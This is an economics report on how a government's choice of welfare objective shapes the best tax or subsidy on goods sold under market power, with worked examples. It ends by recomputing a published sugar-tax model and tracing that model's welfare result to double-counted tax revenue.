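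In the running example production is free and demand is 1 − *p*, so total surplus is *q* − *q*²/2. It keeps rising until everybody buys, at *q* = 1 and a price of zero. The monopolist charges (1 + *t*)/2, so a price of zero requires

$$t = -1,$$

a subsidy of 1 per unit. Without it, the monopolist charges one half and sells to only half of the consumers, although serving the others would cost nothing. The subsidy is an expensive remedy. The treasury pays out 1 per consumer, consumers' surplus rises from 0.125 to 0.5, and profit rises from 0.25 to 1. Total surplus counts this as the ideal outcome because it treats the owners' gain as equal to the taxpayers' loss.

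### When the three terms can be added

All the terms in the government's objective have to be in money. In a logit model one euro is worth α units of utility, so the modeller must divide consumers' utility by α before adding profit. Forgetting to divide would not make the output look wrong, but it would misstate consumer surplus. If α is 1/2, consumer surplus would enter at half its true value, and the subsidy in the running example would shrink from 1 to 1/3.

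Reading *V*(*Q*) off a demand curve also assumes that purchases of the product do not depend on income. If they did, a tax that left people poorer would shift the curve, and so would a rebate. O'Connell and Smith (2023), in *Optimal sin taxation and market power*, checked this assumption for soft drinks in Britain. Richer households buy fewer sugary drinks than poorer ones, but they found no such relationship within the same household as its income changed over time. The difference between households comes from tastes that are correlated with income, so the assumption is reasonable for soft drinks, though it would not be for housing.

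The firm's term must be profit. If a modeller used the syrup maker's sales income instead, leaving out the 2 euros that each bottle costs to make, the best plan would appear to be giving away 10 thousand bottles a week, even though the last 2 thousand are worth 2 thousand euros to the people who take them and cost 4 thousand to produce.

The government's objective must count tax revenue only once. One easy mistake is to add revenue to the firm's pre-tax profit, which still includes the tax the firm will pay. Another is to return the revenue to consumers, include it in their income, and then add it again as revenue. In the running example, either mistake changes the objective to 2*q* − 5*q*²/2, which is largest at *q* = 0.4, so the calculated optimum becomes a tax of 0.2 instead of a subsidy of 1.

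Some models also add a separate penalty for the damage a tax does to the market. In *Platform-Driven Hate Speech*, the government minimises the social cost of hate speech, minus tax revenue, plus a penalty proportional to the square of the tax. The penalty represents administrative costs and distortions, and the objective leaves out the platform's profit. But a leader-follower model already includes the distortion, which is the surplus lost on sales that no longer take place. A quadratic penalty also has the wrong form when the firm has market power. In the running example, the loss from a tax of *t* is *t*²/2 if the suppliers are competitive and *t*/4 + *t*²/8 if there is a monopolist. At a tax of 0.1, the loss is about five times as large under monopoly, because each lost unit was worth much more to the buyer than it cost to make.

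Adding consumers' gains, firms' profits and tax revenue without weights gives a euro the same value whether it goes to a poor buyer, a shareholder or the treasury. This equal weighting is a moral judgement, or at least a convenient assumption, and most of the disagreement about the best tax comes from changing the weights.

### Other objectives, other taxes

The calculations are shorter in terms of the quantity *q*, with each objective a simple quadratic. In the running example *t* = 1 − 2*q*, so consumer surplus is *q*²/2, profit is *q*² and revenue is *q* − 2*q*².

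| Objective | Formula | Best quantity | Best tax | Consumer surplus | Profit | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total surplus | *q* − *q*²/2 | 1 | −1 | 0.500 | 1.000 | −1.000 |
| Consumer surplus plus revenue | *q* − 3*q*²/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.056 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| Revenue alone | *q* − 2*q*² | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0.031 | 0.063 | 0.125 |

Dropping profit from the sum moves the answer by four thirds, while dropping consumer surplus as well adds only another sixth. To see where the sign changes, give profit a weight *w* between 0 and 1. The objective becomes *q* − (3/2 − *w*)*q*², and the best tax is

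$$t = \frac{1-2w}{3-2w}.$$

The best tax is zero when *w* is one half. A government that values the owners' money less than half as much as everybody else's should tax this monopolist, and one that values it more than half as much should subsidise it. A very small weight barely changes the best tax, which is 0.332 instead of 0.333 at *w* = 0.0025.

### The value of public funds

A government may value its own revenue more than private money because the alternative is to raise other taxes, which discourage work or saving. Let λ be the value of one unit of revenue relative to one unit of private money. With consumer surplus and profit both at full weight, the best tax in the running example is

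$$t = \frac{2\lambda - 3}{4\lambda - 3}.$$

When λ is 1.2, the best policy is still a subsidy of one third. At 1.5 it is neither a tax nor a subsidy, at 2 it is a tax of 0.2, and as λ grows the tax approaches the revenue-maximising one half. The formula does not apply when λ is below 1, because every euro the treasury gives the firm then counts as a gain and a larger subsidy is always better.

The threshold for λ is 1.5 because the first cent of tax costs the monopolist and its buyers together one and a half times what the treasury collects. For any monopolist, the threshold is 1 plus the pass-through at a tax of zero. With the demand curve 1/*p*², the firm raises its price by twice the tax, so the threshold is 3. With nine Cournot firms in the running example, it is 1.1. This reasoning assumes that a per-unit tax is the only source of revenue in the market. A percentage tax on a product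 that costs nothing to make takes profit without changing the price, so a government that can use one has no reason to raise money with a per-unit tax.

A higher λ can mean a lower tax on a harmful good. Jaeger (2001), in *Environmental and Distortionary Taxes in Perspective*, reports Bovenberg and de Mooij's finding that when other distorting taxes exist, the best environmental tax is generally lower than the damage from pollution, even if the revenue pays for cuts in those taxes. Higher prices reduce what a wage can buy, so a tax on goods discourages work much as an income tax does. In *Do Distributional Concerns Justify Lower Environmental Taxes?* (2025), the benchmark for the corrective tax is the damage divided by λ, so damage of 1 euro and a λ of 1.25 give a tax of 80 cents. In the one-market formula, the tax rises with λ because the formula takes λ as given and leaves out the tax's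 effects on the labour market, so it fits a small product better than fuel.

Public money can also be worth less than private money, for instance if the government wastes part of it. *Moral Consumers and the Environment* (2026) separates two effects of such waste. Each purchase has an additional social cost because part of the tax paid on it is wasted, which is a reason to tax more. But a higher tax also takes more money from people who go on buying, and part of that money is lost, which is a reason to tax less. Which effect is larger depends on the harm. Suppose competitive firms supply the product in the running example and a fifth of the revenue is wasted. The best tax is then below the harm when the harm is 0.3 (a tax of 0.17) and above it when the harm is 0.7 (a tax of 0.83).

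### External harm under market power

Suppose each unit does harm *h* to people other than the buyer. Total surplus less the harm is *Q* − *Q*²/2 − *hQ*, and it is largest when the price equals *h*, so that people buy only if the product is worth more to them than the damage it does. In the running example *n* Cournot firms charge (1 + *nt*)/(*n* + 1). Setting this equal to *h* gives

$$t = \frac{(n+1)h - 1}{n} = h - \frac{1-h}{n}.$$

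The best tax, *h* − (1 − *h*)/*n*, is 2*h* − 1 for a monopolist. As the number of firms grows, it approaches *h*, the Pigouvian tax, which charges buyers exactly the harm they cause. The term (1 − *h*)/*n* is the firms' mark-up at the best price. Firms with market power already reduce sales by charging this mark-up, so a smaller tax is enough. With a harm of 0.6, the best tax is 0.2 for one firm, 0.4 for two and 0.56 for nine. If the harm is smaller than the untaxed price, 1/(*n* + 1), the best policy is a subsidy even though the product is harmful.

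James Buchanan made this argument in 1969. As Fowlie, Reguant and Ryan (2013), in *Market-Based Emissions Regulation and Industry Dynamics*, relate it, Buchanan held that governments should charge polluters for the whole damage only in "situations of competition". Under monopoly the surplus lost through a further cut in output can exceed the gain from less pollution. Barnett (1980), in *The Pigouvian tax rule under monopoly*, turned the warning into a rule for the tax itself. For a tax on output and a constant unit cost, the rule follows from the monopolist's pricing condition. The best price is the unit cost plus the harm, and the tax that produces it is

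$$t = h - \frac{p}{|\varepsilon|},$$

where ε is the elasticity of demand at that price. The less buyers react to the price, the larger the mark-up and the further the tax falls below the harm.

Taxing a monopolist for the full harm it causes can be worse than not taxing it at all. For a monopolist with a harm of 0.6, total surplus less harm is 0.075 without a tax, 0.08 with the best tax of 0.2, and 0.06 with the full Pigouvian tax of 0.6. In this market the full tax beats no tax only if the harm exceeds two thirds. *Effluent taxation in monopoly markets* credits Asch and Seneca with the general point that the outcome depends on the size of the external cost relative to the monopolist's margin.

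Economists disagree about how much this matters in practice. Oates and Strassmann (1984), cited by Fowlie and colleagues, replied to Buchanan that the gains from a Pigouvian tax will probably far exceed the losses from market power. In *Market structure, pigouvian taxation, and welfare*, Goel and Hsieh (1997) take a middle position, arguing that the tax may still help under monopoly if the distortion from market power is small. The running example is consistent with their view, since with nine firms the full Pigouvian tax is better than no tax whenever the harm exceeds 0.18.

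The American cement industry supports Buchanan's argument. Fowlie and colleagues calculate that if a ton of carbon does 21 dollars of damage, the best carbon price is zero under every scheme they consider. Market power is only part of the reason, because imports replace some domestic cement and producing them also emits carbon. Over the long run, cement makers also respond to a carbon price by closing capacity, which leaves the industry more concentrated. In a model that holds capacity fixed, the losses at the same carbon price are negligible.

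A government with two instruments can avoid the compromise. It can charge the full damage for each ton of emissions, to encourage firms to produce more cleanly, and pay a subsidy for each ton of cement, to keep them from cutting output too far. Fowlie and colleagues find that giving firms free emission permits in proportion to output, which works like such a subsidy, generally does best among the schemes they compare.

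The formula with *n* firms assumes that *n* stays the same. If firms instead pay a fixed cost *F* to enter and keep entering until profit is zero, each firm in the running example sells √*F* and the price is *t* + √*F*. The whole tax passes through to buyers, and the best tax is exactly *h*, with no deduction for market power. The mark-up now only covers the entrants' fixed costs, so it is no longer a profit that society could gain by expanding sales. *Environmental Policy Under Oligopoly with Endogenous Market Structure* shows that the best tax can even exceed the damage when the number of firms responds. Buchanan's deduction is therefore safest for industries that are hard to enter within the period the government is considering.

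### Fairness among consumers

Gao and Luo ask which taxes a government should choose if it cares about inequality among consumers and has no income tax. One of their examples is Washington State, whose constitution bars income taxes. In their model, each consumer privately knows what the monopolist's product is worth to them. The government announces a tax schedule that may depend in any way on how much a consumer buys, and it returns the revenue in equal shares to everyone, including those who buy nothing. The government's objective includes the rebate only as part of consumers' surplus and excludes the monopolist's profit.

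One outcome is defined as fairer than another if, for every fraction of the population, the worst-off people in that fraction's number have at least as much total surplus. Equivalently, its weighted sum of surpluses is at least as high under every set of weights that never increase with a consumer's value for the product. The fairness-efficiency frontier contains the outcomes that no other tax can make fairer in this sense.

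Gao and Luo prove that the government never needs complicated schedules, such as those with rates that rise with the quantity or lotteries for who gets the product. A suitable schedule can lead the monopolist to choose any allocation in which consumers who value the product more get at least as much of it as those who value it less. Each such allocation is a weighted average of simple ones, in which everybody above some cutoff value gets a full unit and everybody below it gets nothing. The weighted surplus is linear in the allocation, so its value for the mixture is the same weighted average of its values for the simple allocations. An average cannot exceed its largest component, so at least one cutoff does as well as the mixture. A per-unit tax with an equal rebate can produce any cutoff.

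For evenly spread values it takes one more step to find which taxes lie on the frontier. At a price *k* the tax is 2*k* − 1, and the rebate to each consumer is (2*k* − 1)(1 − *k*). A small increase in the price costs each of the 1 − *k* buyers that amount and changes everybody's rebate by 3 − 4*k* times as much. Let *g* be the average weight of a buyer relative to the average consumer. The two effects balance when 3 − 4*k* = *g*(1 − *k*), which gives

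$$t = \frac{2-g}{4-g}.$$

If all consumers have equal weight, *g* is 1 and the tax is one third. If only those who buy nothing matter, *g* is 0 and the government sets the tax at one half, which maximises revenue, because these consumers receive only the rebate. Buyers value the product most, so for an inequality-averse government *g* lies between 0 and 1 and the tax lies between one third and one half. Below one third, a higher tax increases total welfare and distributes it more equally. Above one half, a higher tax reduces revenue and makes everyone worse off.

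A tax of one third makes about 61% of consumers better off than no tax. Those who never bought gain 0.111 each, and the buyers who value the good most lose 0.056. A subsidy never appears on this frontier, because it would have to be funded by a charge on everybody, including non-buyers, and the monopolist would keep much of it. Gao and Luo show that the frontier also runs from the surplus-maximising tax to the revenue-maximising tax for other distributions, if high values are at least as common as low ones and the density is log-concave. They leave open when subsidies can be fair without that condition.

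The result also depends on treating people who value a product highly as fortunate. That is reasonable for the handbags and luxury cars Gao and Luo have in mind, but not for insulin, because the people who would pay most for it are ill. A government that gave buyers of a medicine more than the average weight would have *g* above 1, and the same formula would then give a tax below one third. If only the buyers mattered, the best tax would be zero, and even then a subsidy would not help them. The first cent of subsidy would lower the price by half a cent, but because half of all consumers buy, it would also cost each consumer half a cent. A larger subsidy would cost buyers more than it saved them.

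### When profit can be left out

Raising the tax from zero to one third increases the consumers' total, including the rebate, from 0.125 to 0.167 and lowers profit from 0.25 to 0.111. Consumers gain about 4 cents for every 14 that the owners lose, so the policy makes sense only if the government values money to the owners much less than money to consumers.

A national government may not care about profits that go abroad, so Fowlie and colleagues leave the gains of foreign cement makers out of their objective. O'Connell and Smith give profits from soft drinks a low weight because they go mostly to the rich and to foreign residents. In their estimates for Britain, this low weight raises the optimal tax by more than the burden on poorer consumers lowers it.

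A government that places no value on shareholders' income still loses profit-tax revenue when a per-unit tax lowers profit. If it takes a quarter of the monopolist's profit and returns the money to consumers, profit has an effective weight of 0.25, and the best per-unit tax in the running example falls from one third to one fifth. If consumers own the firm, for example through their pension funds, leaving profit out of the government's objective omits part of their income.

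Profit also has to cover the cost of anything the model treats as already built. Suppose the monopolist must spend 0.12 to stay in business. At a tax of one third it earns only 0.111, so it leaves the market, and consumers lose both the product and the rebate. To prevent this, the government would have to keep the tax below 0.307. The case for ignoring profit is strongest when the profit comes from a market position that cost little to acquire and will last regardless of the tax.

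Biancalani, Gnecco and Badia, in *A Game-Theoretical Pricing Model for Green/Non-Green Products*, leave out consumer surplus as well as profit. One firm sells a polluting product now, and another will later sell a green one. Some buyers of the old product go on to buy the new one. The state sets a tax on the polluting product, the first firm sets its price, the state then chooses how much to advertise the green product, and the second firm sets its price. What the authors call social welfare is tax revenue minus the harm from the polluting product, plus the external benefit of the green one, minus the cost of advertising. Their formula for the best tax is equivalent to

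$$\tau = \tfrac12\,\big(a - c + h - s\big),$$

where *a* is the price at which demand for the polluting product vanishes, *c* is its unit cost, *h* is its harm and *s* is the external benefit from the extra green sales that each unit leads to.

If *s* is large enough, the tax is negative and the state subsidises pollution to get more green customers later. With *a* = 10, *c* = 8, *h* = 5 and *s* = 12.5, which correspond to one of the authors' numerical scenarios, the state pays 2.75 per unit. They compare this to American subsidies for plug-in hybrid cars, which may prepare the market for fully electric ones.

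This subsidy is unrelated to market power. When the green product plays no role, the formula gives (1 + *h*)/2 in the running example, far above the 2*h* − 1 that maximises total surplus less harm. With *a* = 18, *c* = 1, *h* = 5 and *s* = 0.25, also within the range they study, their objective gives a tax of about 10.9. Adding the buyers' surplus and the profit from the polluting product to the objective would change this to a subsidy of 7.5. Readers cannot tell from the words "social welfare" alone which of the two objectives is meant.

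### Unequal weights and consumers' mistakes

A more general objective gives each person a separate weight. O'Connell and Smith add up consumers' utilities using such weights, then add λ times tax revenue net of the costs that consumption imposes on the public budget, such as health care. An extra euro for person *i* counts as *gᵢ* euros of revenue, and *gᵢ* is larger for the poor if the government dislikes inequality. The best tax on a group of harmful products starts from the average harm per unit. It is higher if the tax mainly deters the most harmful consumption and lower if the burden falls mainly on people with high weights.

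The deduction for market power also changes when people switch to other products. Suppose sugary drinks have a mark-up of 50 cents and half of the lost sales go to diet drinks with a mark-up of 60 cents. Society loses 50 cents in surplus on each sugary drink that people give up but regains an average of 30 cents on diet drinks, so the deduction is 20 cents instead of 50.

*Do Distributional Concerns Justify Lower Environmental Taxes?* shows that distribution changes the corrective tax on a product only if tastes for it differ between income groups. If the poor buy more of it only because they are poor, a lower tax on it helps them no better than a change in the income tax would. Tastes for sugary drinks in Britain do differ between income groups, since a household does not change its purchases when its income changes.

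Consumers may also harm themselves. Hunt Allcott, Benjamin Lockwood and Dmitry Taubinsky, in *Regressive Sin Taxes, With an Application to the Optimal Soda Tax* (2019), allow for people who drink more soda than is good for them because they know little about nutrition or lack self-control. Economists use the term "internality" for the cost these people overlook. Such consumers are willing to pay more for soda than they gain from it, so the demand curve is an unreliable guide to welfare.

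A tax can then help the people who pay it. Suppose a household buys 100 drinks a year at 1 euro each, and a tax raises the price by one cent. The household pays about 1 euro more. If its demand has an elasticity of −1.5, it buys 1.5 fewer drinks, and if it overlooks 80 cents of harm to itself from each drink, it avoids harm worth 1.20 euros. It therefore gains 20 cents, even before the government returns any revenue. If poor households make larger mistakes or react more strongly to prices, a government that cares more about the poor may want a higher tax. Allcott and colleagues draw this conclusion, contrary to the usual view that such a government should want a lower one.

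"Regressive Sin Taxes, with an Application to the Optimal Soda Tax" combines a survey of nutrition knowledge and self-control with data on household purchases. Holding income tax rates constant, it estimates that the best nationwide American soda tax is 1 to 2.1 cents per ounce. The best tax for a single city could be up to 60% lower, because residents can shop elsewhere. These estimates depend on how accurately the survey measures consumers' mistakes. A survey cannot always distinguish people who drink soda out of ignorance or poor self-control from people who know the health risks and like soda anyway.

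In the running example, damage of *m* per unit that consumers overlook adds to the external harm, so the best tax on a monopolist is 2(*h* + *m*) − 1. If *h* and *m* are both 0.3, the tax is 0.2, whereas a government that ignored consumers' mistakes would subsidise the product by 0.4. In *Soda Tax Incidence and Design under Monopoly*, Cremer, Goulao and Lozachmeur also let the firm choose the recipe. Under competition, a tax on each drink in proportion to its sugar is enough to correct the mistake. A monopolist's market power affects both the number of drinks and the sugar in each, possibly in opposite directions, so the government has to set the tax by weighing both effects against the damage to health.

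## A three-level sugar tax model, recomputed

The sugar-tax model of Geyskens and colleagues has all three levels, and its worked example is small enough to solve by hand. They conclude that the government should take 100% of the price of sugary drinks. With their data and their definition of welfare, however, no tax rate does better than having no tax. The recomputation below is this report's own and uses only their published numbers.

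### The programme and the data

One company sells Coca-Cola (drink 1) and Coca-Cola Zero (drink 0). The government taxes only Coca-Cola, with an ad valorem tax that takes a share *v* of the price consumers pay. Each consumer *i* buys a fixed quantity *Dᵢⱼ* of the drink they prefer, or nothing. The variable *xᵢⱼ* is 1 if consumer *i* buys drink *j* and 0 otherwise.

$$\max_{0\le v\le 1}\;\sum_i\sum_j\big[\ln(1+u_{ij})+D_{ij}\,p_j\big]\,x_{ij}$$

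$$\text{where } p \text{ solves}\quad \max_{p\ge 0}\;\sum_i D_{i0}\,p_0\,x_{i0}+(1-v)\sum_i D_{i1}\,p_1\,x_{i1}$$

$$\text{and } x \text{ solves}\quad \max_{x}\;\sum_i\sum_j u_{ij}\,x_{ij},\qquad x_{ij}\in\{0,1\},\quad \sum_j x_{ij}\le 1 .$$

The utility *uᵢⱼ* is a constant minus a price coefficient times the price. The constant covers personal taste and the effect of health claims and nutritional values on the packaging. The government's objective, in the top line, is the logarithm of consumers' utility plus their total spending. That spending equals the company's after-tax revenue plus the tax, so the tax payment cancels and the rate *v* appears only in the company's line. The tax can therefore change welfare only by changing prices.

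The paper also replaces any negative utility with zero. Taken literally, this rule would make consumers indifferent between buying nothing and buying a drink that is far too expensive. The model breaks ties in favor of the choice that brings the company the most revenue, so the company could sell at any price. But in the paper's results, consumers refuse drinks that are too expensive, so the recomputation lets utility fall below zero.

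The example has three types of consumers, derived from purchase data from the market research company Kantar. Prices are in unspecified currency units.

| Consumers | Units bought | Utility from Coca-Cola | Utility from Zero | Highest price for Coca-Cola | Highest price for Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (like sugar) | 9,942 | 0.94 − 0.20*p*₁ | 0.41 − 0.26*p*₀ | 4.70 | 1.58 |
| Medium (indifferent to sugar) | 9,433 | 0.17 − 0.18*p*₁ | 0.47 − 0.24*p*₀ | 0.94 | 1.96 |
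| Low (dislike sugar) | 11,441 | 0.53 − 0.23*p*₁ | 0.93 − 0.17*p*₀ | 2.30 | 5.47 |

The last two columns convert utility into money by dividing each constant by its price coefficient. A High consumer would pay at most 0.94/0.20 = 4.70 for Coca-Cola, the price at which buying it gives them no utility. The paper's list of price points has 2.13 instead of 2.30 for Low consumers and Coca-Cola, but the error doesn't affect the company's best prices.

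This is the same conversion as in the logit model. Small (2005), in *Fundamentals of Economic Demand Modeling*, calls the divisor the marginal utility of income. A consumer normally has one marginal utility of income, but High consumers here have price coefficients of 0.20 for one drink and 0.26 for the other, so they could choose the drink that gives them the smaller gain in money. The highest prices in the table are still exact for each drink on its own, but comparisons between the two drinks are approximate.

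### Why a short list of prices is enough

Straight lines divide the possible pairs of prices into regions within which no consumer's choice changes. Each consumer adds two budget lines, where the price of a drink equals the most they would pay for it, and one indifference line, where both drinks give them the same utility. Within a region, the company's after-tax revenue is a fixed number times one price plus a fixed number times the other, so it is always largest at a corner of the region.

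At a corner, however, some consumers are indifferent, and the company gets the full revenue only if they choose the drink that earns it more. *The Complexity of Optimal Multidimensional Pricing* (Chen, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2013) gives an example in which the seller has no best prices because ties go the other way. Every buyer values one item at 10, and a second item is worth 8 to half the buyers and 12 to the rest. By charging 10 for the first item and slightly less than 12 for the second, the seller earns almost 11 per buyer. At exactly 12, if buyers choose the first item in a tie, they all take it and the seller earns 10. The seller can therefore get close to 11 but never reach it. Geyskens and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that ties favour the company.

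They leave the proof of their method to the reader. *On the Complexity of Simple and Optimal Deterministic Mechanisms* (2017) contains a full proof for a closely related problem, in which an untaxed seller can also set prices for bundles of items. Like their method, the proof divides the possible prices into regions, finds the best corner of each and compares the corners. A percentage tax only reduces the weight of sugary sales in the company's revenue, so the argument still works.

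With *n* consumers there are 3*n* lines, which cross at no more than 3*n*(3*n* − 1)/2 points. For three consumer types the limit is 36, but some lines are parallel, and the paper lists 27 points. With *m* products, a corner is a point where *m* surfaces meet, and the number of corners grows at most in proportion to *nᵐ*. This is polynomial in the number of consumers if the number of products is fixed, but the number of corners can still be large. A thousand different consumers would give up to 4.5 million corners with two drinks and about 36 billion with three.

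Chen and colleagues prove that the pricing problem is NP-hard when the number of products can grow, even if each product has only three possible values to the buyer and these values are independent across products. This means that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Chen and colleagues also cite earlier results that even a good approximation is hard to find when a buyer's values for different products are correlated. Values are generally correlated in a list of consumer types like the one in the sugar model.

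The search for the best tax is also finite. Each pair of prices gives the company an after-tax revenue that falls in a straight line as the tax rate rises from 0 to 1. At each rate, the company chooses the pair whose line is highest, so it changes its prices only where a different line becomes the highest. Between these rates, prices and purchases stay the same, so welfare is a step function of the tax rate.

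Geyskens and colleagues compute the rate at which the two lines cross for every pair of price points and discard rates outside the range from 0 to 1, such as one of 4.62, or 462%. They then calculate welfare at the remaining rates, of which they list 35. They put the work at no more than *n*²ᵐ steps, up to a constant factor, but their procedure also searches the whole list of price points again for each pair. As printed, it therefore needs up to about *n*³ᵐ steps, which is still polynomial for a fixed number of products. They also extend the method to taxes with several tiers, such as a higher rate for drinks with more sugar. With *L* tiers, the government chooses *L* rates and *L* − 1 sugar thresholds.

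### The company's best prices

The table compares the company's main options. Each revenue is a price times the number of units sold, and the last three columns show what the company keeps.

| Prices and sales | From Coca-Cola | From Zero | Kept with no tax | Kept at 50% | Kept at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coca-Cola at 4.70 to High, Zero at 5.47 to Low | 46,727 | 62,582 | 109,310 | 85,946 | 62,582 |
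| Coca-Cola at 4.70 to High, Zero at 1.96 to Medium and Low | 46,727 | 40,913 | 87,640 | 64,277 | 40,913 |
| Coca-Cola at 0.94 to High and Medium, Zero at 3.62 to Low | 18,213 | 41,416 | 59,629 | 50,523 | 41,416 |
| No Coca-Cola, Zero at 1.58 to everyone | 0 | 48,689 | 48,689 | 48,689 | 48,689 |
| No Coca-Cola, Zero at 5.47 to Low | 0 | 62,582 | 62,582 | 62,582 | 62,582 |

The first option is best at every rate below 100%. With no tax, it collects the highest price that High and Low consumers will pay for their favourite drinks, and adding Medium consumers would lose more revenue than it gains. At 100%, only revenue from Zero counts, and the first option ties for best because no option earns more than 62,582 from it. Each option's after-tax revenue changes linearly with the tax rate, so an option that is best at 0% and ties for best at 100% is also best in between. The company doesn't change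 its prices at any of the other 33 rates on the paper's list.

For the third option, the paper's table of results is also inconsistent with its rule that ties favour the company. Low consumers are indifferent between the two drinks at these prices, and in the table they buy Coca-Cola at 0.94. Under the rule they would buy Zero at 3.62, which raises gross revenue at this point from about 28,967 to 59,629, still far below 109,310.

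### Welfare at each rate

At the best prices, High and Low consumers pay the most they are willing to pay, so their utility is zero and so is ln(1 + 0). Medium consumers buy nothing. Consumers therefore add nothing to welfare, and at any rate *v* below 100% the authors' formula gives

$$\underbrace{62{,}582+(1-v)\cdot 46{,}727}_{\text{company}}+\underbrace{v\cdot 46{,}727}_{\text{treasury}}=109{,}310,$$

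apart from rounding. At a rate of 50%, for example, the company keeps 85,946 and the treasury collects 23,364. At 100%, the company earns nothing from Coca-Cola and is indifferent between keeping its price at 4.70 and pricing it out of the market. Welfare is still 109,310 if it keeps the price and falls to 62,582 if it stops selling the drink.

The authors instead report welfare of 156,037 at a rate of 100%. This is the correct figure with the tax revenue added a second time:

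$$109{,}310+46{,}727=156{,}037.$$

Two price points at which nobody buys Coca-Cola tie with the company's best prices at a tax rate of 100%, because the company then keeps none of the money it would make from Coca-Cola. The paper also states that this tie occurs at a rate of zero, but an untaxed company would lose 46,727 by pricing Coca-Cola out of the market.

Both errors could come from a program that used *v* instead of 1 − *v* for the share of Coca-Cola revenue that the company keeps. At a rate of zero, the company would then appear to keep nothing, which would produce the tie. At a rate of 100%, it would appear to keep the full 109,310 while the treasury also collected 46,727, for a total of 156,037. Forgetting to subtract the tax from the company's revenue would give the same total but would not explain the misplaced tie.

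The search procedure also starts from the wrong value. It begins with the highest welfare at any price point on the list, including prices the company would never choose, and replaces this value whenever a tax rate does at least as well. The error is harmless in the paper's example because the company chooses the price point with the highest welfare. But if the objective were total surplus in money, the highest value on the list would be 127,798, which requires Zero to cost no more than 1.96. No tax rate would lead the company to charge so little, so the procedure would return a tax of zero and a welfare level that this tax does not produce. The correct starting value is welfare at the company's best prices when there is no tax.

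The rule for ties also matters. Without the double counting, every rate below 100% gives the same welfare, and the procedure keeps replacing its answer with the latest rate it has tried. The "optimal" tax then depends on the order in which the program tries the rates. If it worked through the paper's list from left to right, it would end at 100%, provided that the company still sold Coca-Cola at that rate.

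### Faults in the objective

Correcting the arithmetic does not make this a useful model of a sugar tax, because the definition of welfare has problems of its own. It adds the logarithm of utility to amounts of money, and it counts utility once per consumer but spending once per unit. If both drinks were free, the logarithms for the three consumer types would add up to about 1.7, compared with welfare of 109,310 at the company's best prices. Even if each unit sold counted as a separate consumer, free drinks would score only about 17,700. In money, consumers value these drinks at

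$$9{,}942\times 4.70+9{,}433\times 1.96+11{,}441\times 5.47=127{,}798.$$

Since production costs nothing in the model, free drinks would give the largest possible total surplus, but the model's objective ranks them far below monopoly prices.

In effect, the government maximises the company's revenue before tax. An untaxed company already does this for its own benefit, so a tax cannot improve on its choice. The same would hold for other data, as long as the logarithms stayed negligible compared with the revenue.

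The paper describes the company as maximising profit, but the formula includes only revenue and omits production costs. Without those costs, the tax could change prices only by leading the company to steer customers towards Zero, which wouldn't be profitable in this example.

Even a small production cost would change what happens when the tax rate is near 100%. Suppose each unit costs 0.50 to make. The company then earns 4.70(1 − *v*) − 0.50 on each Coca-Cola, and it can't pass the tax on because high consumers won't pay more than 4.70. It therefore stops selling the drink once the rate exceeds about 89%. A tax of 100% would destroy a surplus of 4.20 on each of 9,942 units, or about 41,800 in total. The paper's recommendation would close the market for Coca-Cola, and nothing in the paper's objective would count as a benefit.

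Geyskens and colleagues introduce the tax as a response to obesity, but their objective leaves out the benefit of better health because it has no term for harm from sugar. They also assume that effective information programmes have already made consumers aware of the importance of nutrition, so a tax has few mistakes to correct. O'Connell and Smith, by contrast, start from the harm when they calculate the best tax on soft drinks.

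### What a tax could achieve in this market

When consumers' valuations are measured in money, the largest avoidable loss in this market comes from Medium consumers not buying Zero, rather than from sugar. They would pay up to 1.96 for Zero, so serving them would create a surplus of about 18,500. But the company would have to lower the price for Low consumers too. It would lose 3.51 on each of the 11,441 units Low consumers buy, or 40,158 in total, and gain only 18,489 from Medium consumers. The tax on Coca-Cola does not affect this comparison, so Medium consumers buy nothing at any tax rate below 100%. Even at 100%, serving them would reduce what the company earns from Zero.

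Price caps and subsidies for healthy products, which the paper includes among the government's options, would help them. If the government capped the price of Zero at 1.96, the company would sell it to both Medium and Low consumers and still sell Coca-Cola at 4.70. The company would lose 21,669 and Low consumers would gain 40,158, so total surplus would rise by 18,489 to its maximum of 127,798. A subsidy of about 2.30 per unit of Zero would lead the company to set the same prices, but would cost the treasury about 48,000. Both calculations assume that production costs nothing. If a unit of Zero cost more than 1.96 to make, it would be efficient not to sell it to Medium consumers.

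A per-unit tax on Coca-Cola also has no effect on consumers unless it exceeds 4.70. High consumers already pay the most they are willing to, so the company cannot raise the price and absorbs the whole tax, which means pass-through is zero. At a tax of 4 per unit, it still charges 4.70 and keeps 0.70, and the tax only moves money from the company to the treasury. Above 4.70, the company would lose money on every unit, so it stops selling Coca-Cola and the tax raises no revenue.

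Ending these sales removes a surplus of 4.70 per unit, so it helps only if each unit does more than 4.70 of harm that the consumer ignores. In this market, a sugar tax can stop high consumers from buying Coca-Cola but cannot get them to switch to Zero, which costs 5.47 and is worth only 1.58 to them. Switching would be better than drinking Coca-Cola if the harm exceeded about 3.12, the difference between what the two drinks are worth to them. To get them to buy Zero, the company would have to cut its price to 1.58 for everyone, which would reduce the company's revenue from 62,582 to 48,689.

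Sales end suddenly because the model treats all 9,942 units as if buyers valued them equally. Real consumers differ, so some would stop buying at a lower tax, and the price could change as the tax rose. The paper defends its fixed quantities by arguing that the volume of soft drinks a household buys depends more on its preferences and composition than on price. Even if that is true for small price changes, it is doubtful at a price where the consumer is about to stop buying the drink.

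Actual taxes are much lower than the model's 100%. According to the World Health Organization's *Cheaper drinks will see a rise in noncommunicable diseases and injuries* (2026), at least 116 countries tax sugary drinks, but the median tax is about 2% of the price of a common soda. In the sugar model, a 2% tax would transfer about 935 currency units from the company to the treasury and leave every price and purchase unchanged. This result follows from the model's simplifications, so it doesn't show that real taxes of that size have no effect on consumption.

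### The authors' doubts, and checks that find the error

Geyskens and colleagues call their result surprising. They also note that the company's best prices are the same with and without the tax, and that actual prices for both drinks are far lower than the model predicts. They suggest that the welfare function or the model of consumer behaviour may be too simple, or that firms may irrationally charge too little, and say their approach can help test such assumptions. Competition is a more obvious explanation for the low prices, because a real shopper can buy another brand, whereas someone in the model who refuses both of the company's drinks gets nothing.

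These doubts concern the model's assumptions, but the arithmetic also contains an error. If prices are the same with and without the tax, as the paper observes, consumers buy the same drinks and the paper's formula must give the same welfare. The paper instead reports welfare of 109,310 without a tax and 156,037 with one.

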